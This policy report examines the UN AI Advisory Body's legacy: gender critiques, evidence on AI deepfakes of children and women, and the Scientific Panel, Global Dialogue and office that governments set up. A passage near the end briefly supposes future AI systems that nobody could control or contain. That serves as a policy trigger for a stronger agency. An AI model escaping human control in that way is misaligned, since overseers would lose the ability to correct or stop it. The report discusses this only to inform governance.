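The survey measured opinion, and its sample was not random. The UN invited people from its own networks and added others through referrals, and 57 per cent of respondents lived in the Western group's countries. The survey is decent evidence that experts' sense of the risks depends on who they are, but not of how much discrimination AI causes.

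### IT for Change's critique and the seven recommendations

Before the advisory body finished its work, it heard a direct critique on gender from Anita Gurumurthy, who heads the Indian organisation IT for Change. She took part in the expert session on gender on 7 May 2024 and submitted a paper on the interim report. She made three main points, according to IT for Change's *Gender Critique of UN AI Advisory Body's Report* (2024). The final report addresses them to different degrees.

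Dad's first point was that the advisory body should identify the gender divide in AI across regions. The final report acknowledges a divide. It calls for closing the gender gap in technology, for more women in leadership and for more opportunities for girls, and it notes that women may face a higher risk of losing their jobs to AI in some sectors. It doesn't give the size of the gap in any region, though it includes detailed regional counts of countries missing from AI initiatives.

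She also wanted substantive equality for all genders and for minority communities, meaning equality in people's actual circumstances as well as in written rules. The response to this is weak. The members list unfair treatment based on gender among the risks and report widespread concern about biased AI, but they set no target and no test for whether women's position has improved.

On the third point, data, Gurumurthy recommended the principles of data feminism, which involves asking who collects data, whom the data leave out and who benefits. The advisory body came fairly close to this with its concern for "missing" data and its proposal for data trusts. But its data framework would promote "cultural and linguistic diversity", with no mention of gender.

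None of the seven recommendations mentions women or gender in its formal wording. Only the supporting text does, for instance where the members ask for a scientific panel that is diverse "by region and gender". The recommendations mostly describe institutions, and they don't mention children either. But they do name university students, young researchers, social entrepreneurs and public officials as people the capacity network should serve, so they could have named women too.

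In its comments on the interim report, APC asked for the rights of women, gender non-conforming people and marginalised groups to guide decisions on AI. The final report instead gives that role to human rights in general. Another member with an interest in the subject, AI accountability researcher Abeba Birhane, spoke publicly about it in Donback's 2024 article for Devex.

Adding the word "women" would not have achieved much by itself. A feminist analysis from the Geneva Graduate Institute of the UN's AI dialogue warns against reducing inclusion to the number of women in a room or the money set aside for them. It cites a project in Bangladesh that lent mobile phones to poor women without addressing the causes of their poverty. Still, a recommendation that names a group, unlike a remark in a box, gives campaigners something to hold officials to.

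### New evidence in 2026

The evidence on deepfakes has become much stronger since the advisory body reported. Sonia Livingstone, a member of the new UN Scientific Panel, presented findings from its first preliminary report at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. She said that across 11 Global South countries, up to one child per classroom reported that someone had used AI to make sexually explicit deepfakes of them (Johnson, in *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?*). Hassan cites a 2026 UNICEF study, also of 11 countries, which found that someone had turned photographs of roughly one child in 25 into deepfakes. The two figures may well come from the same research, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

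Even as an upper estimate from children's own reports, one child per classroom is a very large number. It also suggests that the typical victim is a schoolchild with no public profile, whereas Dad's casework and the Oversight Board's 2024 decision centred on women in public life.

Johnson also reports a survey for UN Women of women human rights defenders, activists and journalists. One in four said they had experienced AI-assisted online violence, and 6 per cent had been victims of deepfakes or digitally manipulated images. A policy aimed only at fake images would therefore miss most of the AI-assisted abuse these women report.

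Schnidrig compared AI frameworks from 24 countries with seven international ones, including the EU's AI Act and the Global Digital Compact. Most neglected gender-based violence committed using technology, and they often mentioned fairness or inclusion without audits, indicators or other ways to put them into practice. Laws and agreements on violence against women seldom covered AI.

The overall situation is probably worse, because Schnidrig chose only countries with at least one AI framework that refers to gender equality. None of the 24 countries is in South Asia. She found more promising models in Chile, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, such as human rights impact assessments and binding rules on deepfakes. Her recommendations include making gender-based violence a risk category in AI governance and requiring developers and governments to assess the effects on women before harm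 occurs. The advisory body could have recommended both of these concrete steps in 2024.

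## What governments adopted from the report

By late 2026 the UN General Assembly had approved versions of three of the advisory body's seven recommendations: the scientific panel, the policy dialogue and the AI office. It kept the panel close to the original design, halved the number of dialogue meetings and made the office responsible for much more than AI.

### The Global Digital Compact and the 2025 resolution

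Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. In the compact, they decided to establish an independent scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on AI governance. The advisory body had published its final report three days earlier, so any influence its members had on the compact probably came through their interim report and their briefings to governments. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel traces the panel's origin to both the compact and the advisory body's recommendations.

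The compact left the details open, and governments settled them without a vote on 26 August 2025 in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| | Advisory body's proposal | What governments set up |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 30–50 | 40 |
| Panel's term | 3–5 years at first | 3 years for each member |
| Panel's output | Annual report, quarterly digests, special reports on new risks | Annual report, plus thematic briefs if the panel sees a need |
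| Dialogue meetings | Two a year, one mostly on opportunities and one mostly on risks | One a year, of up to two days |
| AI incidents | Governments voluntarily share serious cases at the dialogue | Not among the listed topics |
| Office | Small AI office reporting to the Secretary-General | Office for all digital and emerging technologies |

The resolution's omission of incident sharing matters more than the shorter timetable. The advisory body wanted governments to tell each other about AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies, much as countries share information on disease outbreaks through the World Health Organization. A minister can still raise such a case at the Global Dialogue, but the resolution includes no request to do so.

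Governments also limited both new bodies to non-military AI. They made human rights one of seven topics for the Global Dialogue, and another topic covers transparency, accountability and human oversight. None of the seven mentions women, but the resolution requires gender balance on the Scientific Panel.

The resolution requires the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources", with no new budget, and only encourages donors to pay travel costs for participants from developing countries. Without that money, a small organisation in Lahore or Kathmandu may be unable to attend.

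### An office without new posts

In the compact, governments asked for an office to coordinate the UN's digital work and absorb the technology envoy's office. The United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 10* now lists that request as completed. The envoy's office, which had supported the advisory body, became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies on 1 January 2025. It advises UN leaders on AI and quantum technologies, among other subjects, and has locations in New York, Geneva and Valencia, according to UN ODET's *Who we are*.

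Guterres had asked for ten new posts. The General Assembly's budget advisers recommended against all ten because they thought converted posts would be enough for the office's initial operations, and the Assembly's budget committee followed this advice, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*. The advisers also wanted a clearer explanation of how the office would avoid duplicating the work of other UN bodies.

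The new office partly matches the advisory body's proposal. The members had asked for a "light and agile" office that would draw on existing UN staff, and the new office does one of the main jobs they had in mind by coordinating the Scientific Panel's secretariat, with staff from the UN's telecommunications and culture agencies. The secretariat doesn't direct the panel's scientific work, and the panel doesn't need UN approval for its findings. The drawback is that the office's staff, which didn't grow as planned, has to split its time between AI and other digital work.

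### Who sits on the Scientific Panel

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats. Guterres chose the candidates, and the General Assembly appointed all of them in February 2026. Dad is not among them. Pakistan's member is Bilal Mateen, who trained as a physician and is chief AI officer at the health organisation PATH.

The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. On 3 March 2026 the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. Ressa's work on press freedom and online information is fairly close to Dad's.

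The panel has 19 women and 21 men, almost exactly the gender balance the advisory body wanted. The field it draws on is far less balanced. Johnson cites a finding from the panel's first report that 88 per cent of leading AI researchers are men.

The results by region are more mixed. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists each person's nationality, so the members can be sorted by UN regional group.

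| Regional group | Member states | Panel members | States per panel member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 | 5.4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 8.3 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 7.7 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 | 1.9 |

Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America and the Caribbean together supply 22 of the 40 members, a narrow majority, but that includes people from Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The Western group has about 15 per cent of the countries and 37.5 per cent of the seats. Measured by population, Asia-Pacific would be the most underrepresented group because it includes India and China.

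Nationality is also a poor guide to where members work. Four of the eight African members teach at universities in Europe or North America, and the members from Iran and from Saint Kitts and Nevis teach in the United States. Some keep close ties with home. Tegawendé Bissyandé, for instance, a professor in Luxembourg, co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso. Still, nationality does little to guarantee the regional knowledge that Dad had in mind in 2023.

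The panel also includes employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The resolution doesn't exclude company staff, but every member must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share an employer or a nationality.

### The vote of February 2026

Governments had created the panel by consensus, but they split over appointing its members. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The US delegate said the UN should stick to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" strategic technologies.

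The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 countries did not vote. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because of his links with Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank.

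The supporters wanted different things from the panel. China asked it to treat capacity building as a "core issue", the European Union stressed scientific independence, and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, wanted fair inclusion in shaping AI governance. The Group had already warned when the resolution passed that its flexibility in the negotiations did not mean it had given up its priorities, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

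The United Kingdom made the most practical request, urging the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. The advisory body never did this, which is one reason nobody can now tell what Dad or any other member argued for.

The American objection seems odd, because the panel cannot regulate anything and may only issue reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". But the United States is home to many of the leading AI companies, so its refusal hurts the UN more than you would expect from the 117 to 2 vote.

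### The Geneva meeting of July 2026

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside a larger UN conference on AI. The Dialogue's co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia. The Scientific Panel, which had first met four months earlier, presented a preliminary report.

Sonia Livingstone, the panel member who presented the finding on children and deepfakes, told the meeting that the evidence of AI-linked violations against individuals and disadvantaged groups was "much more compelling" than the evidence of benefits. She was comparing the quality of the evidence, which is different from finding that AI does more harm than good. Jhalak Kakkar, a digital policy expert from Delhi, asked what to do when economic value ends up far from the communities that AI affects most. The Paris Peace Forum group had raised the same issue in 2022.

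Aneja and Gupta (2026), two researchers at Digital Futures Lab, wrote the most detailed criticism afterwards, *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, for the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors. They welcomed how many people had taken part. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other type of participant. The co-chairs had also asked what the Dialogue could add to existing forums.

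But Aneja and Gupta also found it unclear how anyone would use these suggestions. That is very close to Dad's complaint about Brussels.

They had three larger objections, and also regarded the absence of the United States as a weakness. First, participants in the discussions assumed that more access to AI is good for poorer countries, without asking who profits from its spread or whether it works. Second, speakers and the panel's report described harms but seldom identified the companies and governments responsible. Third, the UN lacks the authority to turn the talks into enforceable commitments, although researchers and campaigners have already documented many of the harms thoroughly.

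The point about access applies equally to the advisory body, which devoted three of its seven recommendations to spreading AI resources more widely. The point about responsibility is stronger. Aneja and Gupta note that the meeting largely left out both warfare and domestic surveillance. The co-chairs had little choice about warfare because the resolution excludes military AI, but the resolution does not exclude domestic surveillance. A forum of governments has an obvious reason to avoid that subject, which Dad raised when she asked who watches the watchers.

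For the next meeting, in New York in May 2027, Aneja and Gupta want formal ways for evidence from affected communities to shape the agenda, and regular regional meetings with their own resources. They also want mandatory disclosure by AI companies and enforceable red lines. The first two changes would mainly take money and goodwill, but disclosure rules and red lines would require governments to accept obligations that the Global Dialogue cannot impose.

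### Why the advisory body did not propose an agency

The advisory body's members concluded from their consultations that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They preferred something the UN could achieve within a year.

The advisory body's political judgement has held up well. Its lighter proposal led to a panel and a working forum in less than two years. A proposal for an agency with inspectors might have led only to years of negotiation, given that governments declined to pay for ten office posts and the United States objected to a panel that only writes reports.

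The members also doubted that the usual model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, would suit AI. Nuclear power depends on specific materials, and states control much of what people need to use them. AI is spread across companies and countries, and the United Nations final report predicts that AI weapons will be inexpensive to build and easy to hide. This prediction is persuasive for small systems but less so for the most advanced ones, which need large computing clusters that inspectors could presumably find.

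The members pointed to the Financial Action Task Force as an option between a discussion forum and an inspectorate. It sets standards against money laundering without a treaty. Countries review each other's compliance, and those that fall short damage their reputations. Neither of the new UN bodies has a comparable review, and adding one would probably be easier than creating an agency.

The members did say what should make governments think again:

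- developers might be about to build AI systems that nobody could control or contain;
- someone might deploy systems that investigators could not trace to any person, company or state;
- AI systems might show signs of "superintelligence", which the members did not see in the systems of 2024.

An agency could then set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify that states keep their obligations and coordinate remedies for harm. Such remedies would partly provide what the victims Dad's helpline deals with lacked, though the body's members were thinking of safety incidents, not individual cases of abuse.

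The weak point in this plan is the warning system. The members admitted that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge, so they wanted the Scientific Panel to commission research on the question and the dialogue to collect information about incidents. Governments adopted the light structure but assigned neither task. The panel can still choose to write a thematic brief on the subject, but nobody is responsible for announcing that AI has crossed one of the thresholds.

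### Guterres's call of November 2026

Guterres soon asked governments for more, urging them on 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, the subject that governments had left out of the 2025 resolution.

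The Secretary-General suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He did not propose a new agency. The next day he told the Security Council that governments should use the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to build this cooperation, and that companies must be accountable too: "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

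Political interest in AI has grown. At the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders in 2026, 135 of them raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). However, raising a concern in a speech does not commit a government to anything, and Guterres will not be there to press the point after he leaves office at the end of December 2026, a date given in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

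His deadline fits the UN calendar. The co-chairs of the New York meeting in May 2027 must hold talks among governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the General Assembly session that opens that September. Governments may also use that review to decide whether the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue continue in their present form.
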